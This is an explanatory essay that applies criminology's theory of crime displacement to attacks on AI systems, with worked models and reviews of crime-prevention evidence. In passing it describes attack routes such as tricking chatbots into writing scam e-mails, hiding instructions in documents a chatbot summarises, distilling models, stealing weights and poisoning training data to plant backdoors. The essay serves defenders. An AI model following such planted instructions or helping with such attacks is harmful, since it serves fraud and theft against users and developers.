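# Threat displacement in AI security: whether attackers blocked at one target move to another

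## What is threat displacement, and what would it mean for an AI system?

Threat displacement is the movement of attackers from a defended target to another target, place, time or method. The idea comes from criminology, where researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether locks, cameras and patrols prevent crime or only push it somewhere else. The same question arises for AI. Suppose some users of a company's chatbot have learned to trick it into writing fraudulent e-mails. The company retrains the model and adds a filter, and the tricks stop working. Those users now have to stop, find a new trick, or go elsewhere, for instance to a rival's chatbot. The company may see its own count of abuse fall in all three cases, because the filter would miss any new trick that works.

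Hardening means making a target more difficult, risky or expensive to attack. The company in the example hardened its safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and account checks meant to stop misuse of a model it hosts. An asset is anything an attacker of an AI system may go after. A route is one way of reaching the attacker's goal, and it consists of an asset and a method. The switching cost is the effort, money, skill and risk involved in changing route.

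### How attackers can move

In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, Guerette (2009) treats crime as displaced only when a preventive measure has caused it to move, so a burglar who changes neighbourhood because he has moved house does not count. Guerette lists five kinds of displacement.

Most people think of displacement as a change of place, as when a street drug market moves from a residential district to a remote one. Similarly, an attacker of an AI system might rent servers in a second country after a company blocks traffic from the first. Place is harder to define online, though. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, proposed that a "cyberplace" has a location, a state and a function, so a website or piece of software could count as one. On that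 view, an attacker who moves to another company's chatbot changes both place and target.

Attackers can also change when they attack. Burglars who can no longer work at night may work by day, and people who misuse a chatbot may wait for the weekend if the company's reviewers watch it only on weekdays.

Target displacement means using the same kind of attack on a different victim or asset. Britain required steering-column locks in new cars from 1970. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, new cars made up 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973, yet the overall theft rate stayed roughly constant because thieves stole older cars without the locks instead. This is one of the few documented cases in which displacement cancelled most of the gain, at least in the short run. The AI equivalent is a user trying the same trick on a less guarded chatbot.

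In tactical displacement, attackers keep the same target but change their method. When British post offices put up screens against over-the-counter robbery, some robbers tried sledgehammers, without much success. A user whose typed tricks no longer work on a chatbot might hide the same instructions in a document and ask the chatbot to summarise it.

Finally, offenders may turn to another type of offence. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), published by the European network of crime-prevention bodies (EUCPN), gives the example of pickpockets who take up shoplifting when police patrol busy places. A fraudster who can no longer get a chatbot to write scam e-mails might steal the chatbot's customer records and sell them. One move can involve several of these changes. For example, someone who gives up on tricking a model and steals a copy of it has changed both asset and method.

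Sometimes an attack continues because new people take it up, as when police arrest the dealers on a corner and other dealers move in. *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* (Barnes, 1995) reports that the criminologists Barr and Pease counted this as a sixth form of displacement. It is more usually called replacement because, as Guerette explains, displacement is a change that offenders make so that they can carry on when their opportunities shrink, and the new dealers have changed nothing to get round a defence. The distinction affects how a company should respond to an attack. If police arrest a gang that sells stolen chatbot accounts and a second gang takes over its customers, the accounts are as easy to steal as before, and the company should harden its logins. If the company has already hardened its logins and the first gang has turned to bribing staff, hardening them further will not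 help.

### Effects beyond the defended target

A defence can also protect things it does not cover. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994) named this effect and described it as the opposite of displacement. Its clearest example is a fleet of 80 double-deck buses in the north of England. The operator fitted working cameras to two buses and dummy cameras to three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because schoolchildren did not know which buses had cameras. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a similar case at an English university, where thefts and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 incidents in one year to 65 in the next after a new camera system was installed. Incidents fell just as much in the one car park that the cameras could not see. An AI company that publicised its bans of abusive chatbot users might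 hope to deter abuse of its less protected image generator as well.

Displacement does not necessarily cancel the value of a defence. It is benign if it leaves matters better than before and malign if it leaves them worse. In an example from Guerette, a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area while 50 more occur in another, a net reduction of 50 crimes. Displacement can also be benign when the new crimes are less serious, or when they fall on people better able to bear them. For the chatbot, displacement would be benign if blocked users settled for a weaker model that gave them poorer help, and malign if they ran an equally capable model on their own machines, where nobody could monitor or ban them.

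Whether displacement is a good outcome depends on whose losses one counts. Barnes observes that it benefits the target that escapes the attack, whatever happens elsewhere. A company that looks only at its own incident log cannot tell whether attacks were prevented or displaced, or whether any displacement was benign or malign.

### What there is to attack

A blocked attacker's next move depends on what the attacker wanted. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) adopts a division of AI crime into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. The fraudster in the opening example commits a crime with AI and can use any tool that writes a convincing e-mail. A rival firm that wants the model itself has far fewer substitutes.

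Official lists of AI assets go back at least to *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Newer work often starts with assets specific to AI, such as the training data, model parameters and programming interfaces named in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That list is too short for studying displacement because attackers can also influence an AI system through ordinary hardware and software weaknesses, as *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) emphasizes to defenders. A fuller list has seven entries.

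- The hosted model runs on its owner's servers and answers through a website or programming interface. An attacker who tricks it gets its help with work that its safeguards should refuse. An attacker who queries it patiently can train a second model on its answers, which is called distillation.
- Accounts give a thief the use of the model at somebody else's expense and under somebody else's name, often with that person's past conversations as well.
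- Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run it without the owner's safeguards, an outcome that RAND, the American research institute, describes as "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download such an open-weight model without stealing anything.
- Training data lets an attacker shape a model before it exists. By slipping in poisoned examples, as *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) explains, an attacker can degrade the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The data may also be worth stealing for its own sake.
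- Software and hardware suppliers offer a way in through components that the developer trusts. A tampered component can turn a harmless model into a means of running the attacker's code or leaking data, according to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025). On the hardware side, AI chips bring drivers and firmware of their own, which guidance from America's National Security Agency and its allies treats as extra points of attack, as TechInformed reported.
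- Staff and operators, the latter being the people who run, supervise or administer a system, have permissions that an attacker can borrow by deceiving, bribing or threatening them. The same goes for a human in the loop, a person who must act or approve before a system's action takes effect.
- Data centres house the machines, so physical access may let an intruder copy what is on them or put the service out of action.

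The last two entries tend to get less attention than the model, but filtering a chatbot's answers does not stop an attacker from using a cooling contractor's badge to enter a data centre. Commenters on a concept paper from NIST (2025), the American standards agency, raised both data centres and the human in the loop. The European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also has separate principles for infrastructure and the supply chain.

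### Three tests for displacement

A company that hardens one asset and then sees more attacks on another has some reason to suspect displacement. Three tests help to check this: whether the attackers are the same people or have the same goal, whether the rise followed the hardening, and whether it is larger than the rise that would have happened anyway. All three assume that the hardening worked, because attacks on the hardened asset must have fallen for any to have been displaced.

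*The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes a case in Newport News, Virginia, that shows why it is necessary to look at the attackers. Police closed a street-corner marijuana market, and people said that the trade had moved to another market. The other market was much smaller and sold heroin, and none of the marijuana dealers ever appeared there. AI companies will rarely know their attackers this well, so a shared goal has to serve as a weaker substitute for identity. Using a shared goal also makes it possible to count people who learn of a defence second-hand. Barnes argues that burglars who avoid a neighbourhood after hearing of an arrest there are displaced in every sense that matters, even though no defence blocked them directly, but excludes offenders who switch only because the alternative pays better.

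It is hard to say how soon a new offence must follow a blocked one to count as displacement. One study of burglars counted them as displaced only if they would normally commit another offence of any kind on the same day, a limit that Gabor, another criminologist, thought too narrow. At the other extreme, one could say that young robbers of convenience stores are displaced from bank burglary, which security technology had made too difficult years before they began. Guerette recommends measuring before and after the defence is introduced, preferably several times after, since displacement may emerge gradually. For an AI company, the earlier measurement is the harder one to get, because it requires counts of attacks on staff and suppliers from a period when the company was focused on protecting its chatbot.

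To judge the size of the rise, Guerette compares three areas: the defended one, a catchment, and a control. The catchment is made up of the places or targets to which displaced attacks would most plausibly move. The control resembles the defended area but lies beyond the reach of the defence. Take an invented case in which a company hardens its chatbot and deceptive e-mails to its staff then rise from 40 a month to 70. Over the same period, such e-mails at similar companies that changed nothing rise from 200 to 300, or by half. The company should have expected its own figure to reach 60 without any displacement:

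excess = 70 − 40 × (300 ÷ 200) = 10

Of the 30 additional e-mails, displacement could account for about ten. That estimate assumes that none of the blocked attackers went to the similar companies used as a control. If some did, they raised the expected figure and hid part of the displacement. Diffusion also distorts comparisons. Anyone who had used the unwatched university car park as a control would have concluded that the cameras did nothing.

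Displacement can also happen without any test detecting it. Pease, quoted by Clarke and Weisburd, pointed out that if some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, even total displacement would be hidden by the normal variation in crime rates. Attackers of AI systems could spread out just as thinly, since they have seven kinds of asset and many companies to choose from.

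### Growth that looks like displacement

Attacks on AI systems would probably be rising even if no company had hardened anything. Organisations are putting AI into more products, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the models themselves among the new targets this creates, along with more code and services to protect. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security vendor Trend Micro, counts more than 6,000 distinct AI-related vulnerabilities since 2018, with a record surge in 2025. Vulnerabilities are not attacks, and people find more of them when they look harder. Still, if a company hardened its chatbot in 2025 and then found more trouble in its supply chain, a general rise in attacks would be an obvious explanation besides displacement.

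AI also adds attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models this as "volume uplift", the number of attempts times the number of actors with AI, divided by the same product without it. The ratio is above one in most of the paper's scenarios, partly because AI encourages people to attempt attacks they would not have tried before, although it falls in one espionage scenario. These newcomers are not displaced attackers, since nobody had blocked them. The paper also models "target uplift", the extent to which AI lets criminals who used to attack small victims take on larger and perhaps better-defended ones. To the large victim, this looks just like target displacement, because unfamiliar attackers arrive from somewhere else, but they moved because they had gained a new ability.

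Overall growth in attacks can also hide a diffuse benefit. If attacks on all assets double but attacks on a company's suppliers rise by only 50%, hardening the company's chatbot may have helped protect its suppliers too.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of displacement between the assets of AI systems. The closest work, by Ife and colleagues, compares crime prevention with information security, matching fences and locks with passwords and firewalls, but it covers cybercrime in general. The AI examples for each type of displacement here are therefore inferences from how the assets work and how other offenders behave. Reviews of ordinary crime mostly find partial displacement or none, but whether that holds for someone trying to steal a model's weights is unknown.

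## Why would a blocked attacker move, and why might they stop?

Criminologists have two opposed accounts of what offenders do when a defence stops them. On the hydraulic view, the motive to offend is fixed, so crime that police suppress in one place reappears in another. On the rational-choice view, offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, and some stop because nothing else seems worth the trouble. Both accounts concern offenders such as burglars and robbers, so applying them to attackers of AI systems is an inference.

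### Is the amount of crime fixed?

On the hydraulic view, upbringing, character and social conditions determine how much crime occurs, and locks and cameras only change where it happens. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* describes two arguments for this view. Some people believed that an urge to offend builds up until the offender releases it. Others believed that professional criminals and drug addicts have to earn a certain income from crime to keep up their way of life. On either argument, reducing crime would require changing the offenders.

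Few criminologists seem to believe that displacement makes crime prevention pointless. In 1995, Barnes could find almost nobody who had argued this in print in the previous 15 years. The people who set out the argument were supporters of crime prevention who wanted to refute it, and someone who believed it might have made a better case.

Some evidence contradicts the idea of a fixed criminal income. Hesseling's *Displacement*, a 1994 review of 55 publications, describes a study of 89 drug users in Amsterdam whose use of heroin and cocaine varied over time, as did their inclination to commit crimes to pay for it. In another study, of 30 active burglars who were addicts, those put off by a neighbour, a dog or an alarm sometimes found another house. Just as often they borrowed money, sold something they had come by honestly, or went shoplifting. Switching to shoplifting is still displacement,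 but the burglars who borrowed money had stopped offending for the time being.

The British criminologist Nick Tilley uses a thought experiment to argue against the pure hydraulic view, in which the total amount of crime is fixed. Suppose someone removed every existing security measure. Crime would surely rise. But if removing security raises crime, then adding security must lower it, so the total cannot be fixed. This is a good argument, but we can't learn much from it about any single measure, because a lock on one door may still send the burglar next door even if locks on all doors would reduce burglary.

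The history of car theft is close to a real version of the experiment. In a study of the long fall in crime in most advanced countries, Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni (2014) found strong evidence that vehicle theft fell because of more and better security. Covering old cars as well as new ones seems to have mattered. Germany required steering locks in both, whereas Britain had required them only in new cars, and German thefts fell at once and stayed down.

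### Weighing effort, risk and reward

*Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) uses rational-choice theory to explain displacement through the offender's decisions. Each kind of crime has its own mix of opportunities, costs and benefits, which Cornish and Clarke call its choice-structuring properties. On this view, an offender who can no longer commit one crime will switch to another only if its mix is also acceptable. The theory assumes only limited rationality, since offenders decide quickly, with incomplete information, and often by rule of thumb.

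A German law on motorcycle helmets shows how much the mix of rewards and difficulty can matter. From mid-1980, riders without helmets had to pay a fine, and motorcycle thefts began to fall because a thief who had not brought a helmet was now easy to spot. Hesseling reports that car thefts rose only slightly afterwards and that bicycle thefts fell. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither cars nor bicycles gave the thrill of a motorcycle. Cars may also have been harder to steal, and bicycles are less useful for getting around. Similarly, someone who tricks a chatbot for the fun of outwitting it may not switch to buying stolen passwords, because that would not be much fun.

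Clarke and Weisburd place the rational-choice view between two extremes, the hydraulic view and routine activity theory. In routine activity theory, the amount of crime depends on how often a likely offender meets a suitable target that nobody is guarding. Fewer targets and more guardians therefore mean less crime, and the theory gives no reason to expect displacement. On the rational-choice view, displacement depends on whether some other crime offers roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort.

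### What burglars say they do

Hesseling describes interviews in which the criminologists Bennett and Wright asked 128 people in prison for burglary what they did when they were blocked. Nearly half said they had never had to abandon a burglary. Of the rest, 43% said they had committed their crime elsewhere, 41% had given up for a while or for good, and 16% said it depended on the circumstances. Some took a failed attempt as a sign of bad luck and stopped.

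The popular 43% figure represents only about 30 people. Barnes questions interviews of this kind because the samples are small, the prisoners volunteer, and they tend to be older and more experienced than other offenders, who may differ in how readily they move. The study behind the 43% also counted only same-day switches as displacement, so it would have counted someone who burgled a different house the next week as having given up.

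Dutch burglars were more persistent. In a similar study that Hesseling cites, 72% of those who had failed to break into a house said they had chosen another target. The interviewers also asked what the burglars would do if they could not complete a burglary. The answers were other targets (30%), other crimes (36%), different methods (25%) and giving up altogether (4%). Hesseling counts two-thirds of these answers as displacement, apparently leaving out changes of method. Including them would raise the share to about nine in ten. However, answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people would do, and a burglar who says he would switch to fraud may not know how to commit it.

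Hesseling doubts that the results apply to offenders in general, because these studies dealt with committed offenders, and people with shorter criminal histories are probably less likely to move. Even committed offenders differed widely. Researchers in Groningen, the Netherlands, sorted 62 addicts into seven groups and found that three groups, containing half the addicts, were inclined to displace. One of these groups had long criminal careers and was likely to become more aggressive when blocked. Others in the study had stopped using drugs or fitted drug use into an otherwise ordinary life.

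Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, explain such differences by separating the decision to be ready to commit a kind of crime from the later decision about how to carry it out on a particular occasion. Predatory offenders have few scruples and stay ready. What they call mundane offenders, mostly law-abiding people who pilfer at work or drive home drunk, are only provisionally ready, and their scruples can stop them. The third type, provoked offenders, react to frustration or pressure in the situation itself.

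If the distinction between predatory and mundane offenders holds, a predatory offender stopped by a lock still intends to offend and has a reason to look elsewhere, while a mundane offender stopped by the same lock may reconsider offending at all. Among people who misuse a chatbot, professional fraudsters would presumably resemble the predatory type, while a student who wants a forbidden answer to a homework question is closer to the mundane one. A refusal that reminds the student of the rules might be enough to make them stop.

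### Motivation, familiarity and opportunity

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names three factors that largely determine whether displacement occurs, the first of which is motivation. Career criminals are more likely to move than opportunists, and people who offend for money are more likely to move than those who act out of anger, whose offences depend heavily on the situation.

In 1993 the criminologist John Eck proposed "familiarity decay", the idea that offenders become less likely to take an opportunity the further it lies from the places they know through daily life. Exploring an unfamiliar place, judging its risks and planning a way out are all harder. Offenders also learn their methods from friends and practice, so they tend to prefer targets on which those methods still work. Familiar targets therefore take less effort to switch to. An attacker blocked at one chatbot would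 be more likely to try another, where the old tricks may still work, than to break into a data centre.

The third factor is opportunity, the supply of other suitable targets within reach. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* illustrates this with a map on which a few places resemble the original trouble spot. Displaced crime would most likely move to the nearest of them, but a river cuts some of them off. Other offenders can also be a barrier, since established drug dealers do not want newcomers in their territory.

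Researchers have rarely used these factors to predict how much crime a measure would move, and more often use them to explain the result afterwards. When police, the local authority and residents acted together against street prostitution in Finsbury Park, London, the trade almost vanished and very little of it reappeared nearby. Matthews put this down to weak commitment, because many of the women were only marginally attached to the work and some had travelled in by train for the day. A similar effort in another part of London did move the trade, and the explanation given was that the women there were more committed. Both explanations may well be true, but they would be more convincing if someone had measured commitment in advance.

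The factors can also lead to opposite predictions. Criminologists use the term crime attractor for a place that offenders travel to because they know it offers good opportunities, such as a drug market. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, closing an attractor is particularly likely to push crime into the surrounding streets, because offenders know the area. Other criminologists reason that if a place draws offenders because of its special features, few other places will suit them as well, so closing it should eliminate much of the crime. The two views differ on whether familiarity or opportunity matters more, and the theory provides no way to weigh them.

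### Why attacks can fall on things the defence does not cover

Clarke and Weisburd explain diffusion of benefits by two mechanisms. The first, which they call deterrence, occurs when offenders overestimate how far a threat of detection reaches. The cameras on a few buses in the north of England seem to have had this effect on schoolchildren. After a university library installed an electronic security system, thefts of audiovisual cassettes fell as much as thefts of books, although the system could not detect cassettes. When security staff at a New Jersey electronics store began counting the camcorders and video recorders in stock every day, employees stole fewer of those and also fewer portable CD players, apparently because they did not know which goods were counted.

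The second mechanism is discouragement, in which the reward no longer justifies the effort even though the risk of arrest is no higher. On a British housing estate, burglars had been breaking into homes to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. As part of a wider set of measures, the meters were removed from homes that had already been burgled, and the risk of burglary then fell across the whole estate. Clarke and Weisburd argue that burglars could pick houses at random while most had a meter full of cash, but that finding a meter took too much work once some houses had none. Similarly, when new parking meters began to reject fake coins, drivers also used fewer fake coins in the old meters, perhaps because they had stopped carrying them.

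Because deterrence depends on a mistaken belief, it can wear off as offenders learn the truth. In 1965 New York put extra police on the subway from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Robberies fell sharply by day as well as by night, but Hesseling reports that the effect faded after about eight months and that daytime robberies then climbed faster than those at night. An AI company that advertises its bans should perhaps expect their deterrent effect to fade too, because users can test whether the company is really watching its image generator and tell each other what they find. Discouragement may last longer, since it comes from real work the attacker would have to do.

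### A small model of the attacker's choice

An invented example shows how these ideas fit together. Suppose that an attacker of an AI company values each route as follows:

value of a route = p × V − c

Here p is the chance of success, V is what the goal is worth to the attacker, and c is the effort, money and risk involved. The attacker takes the route with the highest value unless the outside option, worth 10, is better. The outside option is whatever the attacker would do instead of attacking, such as paying for a service, earning money honestly or doing nothing.

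An attacker can trick the company's chatbot (p = 0.6, c = 10) or steal a customer's account (p = 0.4, c = 15). The company then hardens the chatbot, which cuts the chance of a successful trick from 0.6 to 0.1. The table gives the value of each route to an attacker who cares a great deal about the goal (V = 100) and to one who cares less (V = 40).

| Attacker | Trick the chatbot, before | Trick the chatbot, after | Steal an account | Outside option |
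|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 100 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| V = 40 | 14 | −6 | 1 | 10 |

Before the hardening, both attackers trick the chatbot. Afterwards, the attacker with V = 100 moves to stealing accounts, which is worth 25 to them, and succeeds 40% of the time instead of 60%. The attacker with V = 40 stops, because stealing an account is worth only 1 to them. Tricking the chatbot was worthwhile for any attacker with V above about 33, but stealing an account is worthwhile only above 62.5. The hardening therefore stops attackers between those two values and displaces those above 62.5.

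How much displacement the company causes depends on who its attackers are. If 80 of 100 attackers have V = 40 and the other 20 have V = 100, the hardening displaces those 20, and the expected number of successful attacks falls from 60 to 8. With the proportions reversed, the hardening displaces 80 attackers, and expected successes fall from 60 to 32. If stealing an account also does twice as much harm as tricking the chatbot, because it hurts the account's owner too, the 32 thefts do as much harm as 64 successful tricks. That is slightly more than the harm from the original 60, so the displacement is malign.

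The outside option matters just as much. If it were worth 0 instead of 10, the attacker with V = 40 would also move to stealing accounts, which is worth 1 to them. The hydraulic view in effect assumes that the outside option is so bad that any crime beats it. A new opportunity can also make an attacker move instead of stopping. Suppose that a rival's weaker chatbot gives the attacker a 0.5 chance of success at a cost of 8. Using it is worth 12 to the attacker with V = 40, who now moves because 12 is more than the outside option of 10. It is worth 42 to the attacker with V = 100, who chooses it over stealing accounts.

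Diffusion can be modeled as a change in what attackers believe. Suppose the attacker with V = 100 hears about the hardening and wrongly concludes that the company is also watching its logins. The expected cost of stealing an account might then rise from 15 to 35, leaving the route worth 5, and the attacker stops. This is deterrence. If the attacker instead decides that stolen accounts will rarely work, and lowers their estimate of the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.2, the route is also worth 5, but the effect is called discouragement.

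### What the model leaves out

Real attackers do not know p and c and have to learn them by trying. They may keep attacking a hardened chatbot for weeks because it used to work, or give up on one they could still have tricked. Looking for a better route also takes time, and an attacker cannot tell beforehand whether the search will succeed. Even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new territory or learn new skills, so crime may dip for a while even if all of them eventually move.

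The model leaves out habit and patience, which can keep an attacker in place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing thinks offenders are more likely to try to wait out a crackdown than to move, which would explain why the effects of crackdowns fade. The model also leaves out scruples. For its attacker, tricking a chatbot and stealing a stranger's account differ only in p and c, whereas Cornish and Clarke's mundane offender might trick the chatbot but never consider stealing the account. A defence could even raise V. The psychologist Richard Wortley has argued that heavy-handed controls can provoke people into offending, and Cornish and Clarke accept that petty or unenforceable rules may come across as a challenge.

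The model's most important omission for AI may be learning. It treats the fall in p from 0.6 to 0.1 as permanent, but attackers look for new tricks and share them. Once the chance of tricking the hardened chatbot climbs back above 0.35, the attacker with V = 100 does better by returning to it than by stealing accounts, and the displacement reverses. The attacker with V = 40 returns only once the chance exceeds 0.5. However, an attacker who has meanwhile become good at stealing accounts has a lower c for that route and may not return.

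## What have studies of ordinary crime found?

Criminologists who reviewed evaluations of crime-prevention schemes found displacement in a minority of the cases where researchers had looked for it. When displacement did occur, it was usually smaller than the scheme's reduction in crime, and diffusion of benefits was about as common as displacement. However, most of the evidence concerns crime moving to nearby streets. There is less evidence on changes of target, time or method, and it is less reassuring. Changes of target and method seem most relevant to AI systems.

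### Measuring displacement

A standard evaluation counts crimes before and after a scheme in the treated area, where the scheme operates, and also in a catchment and a control area. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, combined these counts in a single number, the weighted displacement quotient, which they applied to 21 burglary-prevention programmes in northern England. Let T stand for the number of crimes in the treated area, D for the catchment and C for the control area, with 0 for the period before the scheme and 1 for the period after it:

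quotient = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) ÷ (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)

Dividing by the control area takes out changes that affected the whole city. The part after the division sign measures how much crime in the treated area changed relative to the control area, and the part before it does the same for the catchment. In an invented case, crime falls from 100 to 60 in the treated area, rises from 100 to 110 in the catchment, and stays at 400 in the control area:

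quotient = (110/400 − 100/400) ÷ (60/400 − 100/400) = 0.025 ÷ (−0.1) = −0.25

A negative quotient indicates displacement, so −0.25 means that displacement to the catchment offset a quarter of the gain. At −1, displacement cancels the whole gain, and below −1 the scheme has done more harm than good. A positive quotient indicates diffusion, which exceeds the direct effect if the quotient is above 1.

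Guerette also gives a formula for the total net effect, which is the number of crimes prevented in the treated area and catchment together:

total net effect = [T₀ × (C₁/C₀) − T₁] + [D₀ × (C₁/C₀) − D₁]

Each bracket is the number of crimes expected from the control area's trend minus the number that happened. In the invented case, the total net effect is (100 − 60) + (100 − 110), or 30 crimes prevented. Dividing the second bracket by the first gives the quotient again, −10 ÷ 40 = −0.25. The quotient shows the proportion of the gain offset by displacement, and the total net effect shows how many crimes were prevented after accounting for it.

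Guerette applies both formulas to a police project in a deprived neighbourhood of rented homes in Lancashire, England. Crime fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the catchment, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The total net effect was about 131 crimes prevented, about 27 of them in the catchment. The guide reports a quotient of 0.411, but its own counts give 0.26. Both figures indicate some diffusion, smaller than the direct effect.

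The quotient can mislead when a scheme has failed. If crime rises in both the treated area and the catchment, relative to the control area, the numerator and denominator are both positive and the result looks like diffusion. Evaluators therefore need to check that crime in the treated area fell before they interpret the quotient.

Bowers and Johnson also warn that the result depends on the choice of control area. The table repeats the invented case with three different trends in the control area. The treated area still goes from 100 to 60 and the catchment from 100 to 110.

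| Crime in the control area | Gain in the treated area | Gain in the catchment | Quotient | Total net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 400 to 360 | 30 | −20 | −0.67 | 10 |
| Stays at 400 | 40 | −10 | −0.25 | 30 |
| Rises from 400 to 440 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A 10% change in the control area is enough to move the result from no displacement to a loss of a quarter of the scheme's gain, and another 10% raises the loss to two-thirds. An AI company that used similar companies as its control would have the same problem.

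Crime counts also vary by chance. If crimes happen independently at a steady rate, an area that averages 100 crimes a year will often record 90 or 110. The catchment's rise from 100 to 110 could therefore be chance, whereas a fall from 100 to 60 is very unlikely to be. Real crime tends to come in bursts, so the counts vary even more. A single evaluation can easily give good evidence that a scheme worked and almost none about whether it displaced crime, which is one reason to pool the results of many evaluations.

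### What the reviews found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the largest review of schemes that resemble hardening an AI system. It covers situational crime prevention, which means changing a setting to make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for instance with locks, lighting or cameras. Guerette and Bowers found 102 evaluations that had looked for displacement or diffusion, or that gave enough information for someone else to do so. These yielded 574 observations, because many evaluations covered several areas, types of crime or types of displacement. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

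Guerette's guide breaks the results down by type. Its table adds up to 572 observations, two short of the total.

| What might have changed | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

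The overall balance between displacement and diffusion depends heavily on the figures for place. Diffusion was more common than displacement there but less common in every other row. Without place, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 observations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%).

These figures may exaggerate the other types of displacement. Evaluators probably look for a change of time or target mainly when they have some reason to expect one, and the 36% for time is based on only 31 observations, so a few different results would change it substantially. Still, the reassuring claim that diffusion is as common as displacement applies mainly to places, because evaluators checked for a change of target in only 14% of observations and for a change of method in 9%.

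All of these percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently judged whether each observation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many evaluations had designs too weak to show whether either had occurred, and a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving any data. The 26% is therefore the share of observations with evidence consistent with displacement, and doesn't measure how much crime moved.

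Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to estimate the size of the effects on nearby places. When displacement occurred in these, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime in the treated area, so on average the schemes still reduced crime. This is better evidence than the percentages, but it comes from only about one evaluation in eight and covers only movement from place to place.

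Earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions with cruder methods. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that Eck reviewed 33 studies in 1993 and found substantial displacement in only three. In Hesseling's review, 40% of the publications reported no displacement, which leaves up to 60% that found at least some. Six of the publications that reported no displacement also reported diffusion. The two reviews are compatible because a study can find some displacement without finding a substantial amount.

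Larger programmes also show little displacement. Evaluators of the New Deal for Communities, a British programme for deprived neighbourhoods, examined 383 zones around the areas that received help. They found diffusion to nearby places in 23% of the zones, displacement in 2%, and neither in 75%. The zones also showed more diffusion than displacement across types of offence. However, the programme was a broad community development effort that may have reduced some people's motive to offend as well as their opportunities, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a defender only blocks an opportunity.

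### Reviews of police work

Police patrols and crackdowns differ from locks because they are often temporary and may lead to arrests. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, found 44 evaluations of police work concentrated on particular areas. Seventeen reported displacement to nearby places, 24 reported none, and in three the answer was unknown. Only 16 had suitable counts for a treated area, a nearby catchment area and a control area, and Bowers and colleagues averaged the results of these in a meta-analysis.

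Their measure is a ratio that compares the expected number of crimes with the actual number:

ratio = (crimes before × control area's crimes after) ÷ (crimes after × control area's crimes before)

A ratio above 1 means crime fell relative to the control area. In the invented case above, the ratio is 1.67 for the treated area and 0.91 for the catchment. If displacement were common and large, the average ratio for catchments would be well below 1.

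Many evaluations reported several sets of figures, for example for burglary and for disorder, so Bowers and colleagues calculated the averages first with the most favourable set from each evaluation and then with the least favourable. With the most favourable figures, the average ratio was 1.39 in the treated areas and 1.14 in the catchments, or about 28% and 12% less crime than expected. With the least favourable, the ratios were 1.15 and 1.04, or about 13% and 4% less crime, and the 4% reduction was too small to distinguish from no change. They also tried 1,000 random combinations of the figures, and again found a clear reduction in the treated areas and an uncertain one in the catchments.

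Five of the evaluations assigned areas at random to receive extra policing, so they give the strongest evidence that the policing caused the change. Their average ratios were 1.34 in the treated areas and 1.15 in the catchments. The type of police work may also have mattered. The catchments showed no change on average where police mainly put more officers on the street. They showed a hint of diffusion where police studied a local problem and designed a response to it, or worked closely with residents, but this could have been chance.

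Bowers and colleagues considered two reasons why these results might be too favourable. First, evaluators may not publish disappointing results. A statistical correction for this lowered the most favourable estimate for treated areas from 1.40 to 1.21 and the one for catchments from 1.15 to 1.10, so both remained above 1. Second, police may have arrested offenders who would otherwise have committed crimes in the catchment. Bowers and colleagues thought this an unlikely explanation because situational measures, which mostly do not involve arrests, gave similar results. But the possible effect of arrests makes the police evidence harder to apply to a company that bans an account, since the person behind the account can open another.

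A 2014 review looked for displacement and diffusion in areas larger than hot spots, the small clusters of streets that police usually target. The reviewers found 43 studies and could combine the results of 20. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, and there was no significant evidence of displacement or diffusion overall.

### Why one review found far more of both

The security research centre CREST reviewed studies published up to March 2021 and reported much higher figures. Of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some sign of it, as did 30 (91%) of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion.

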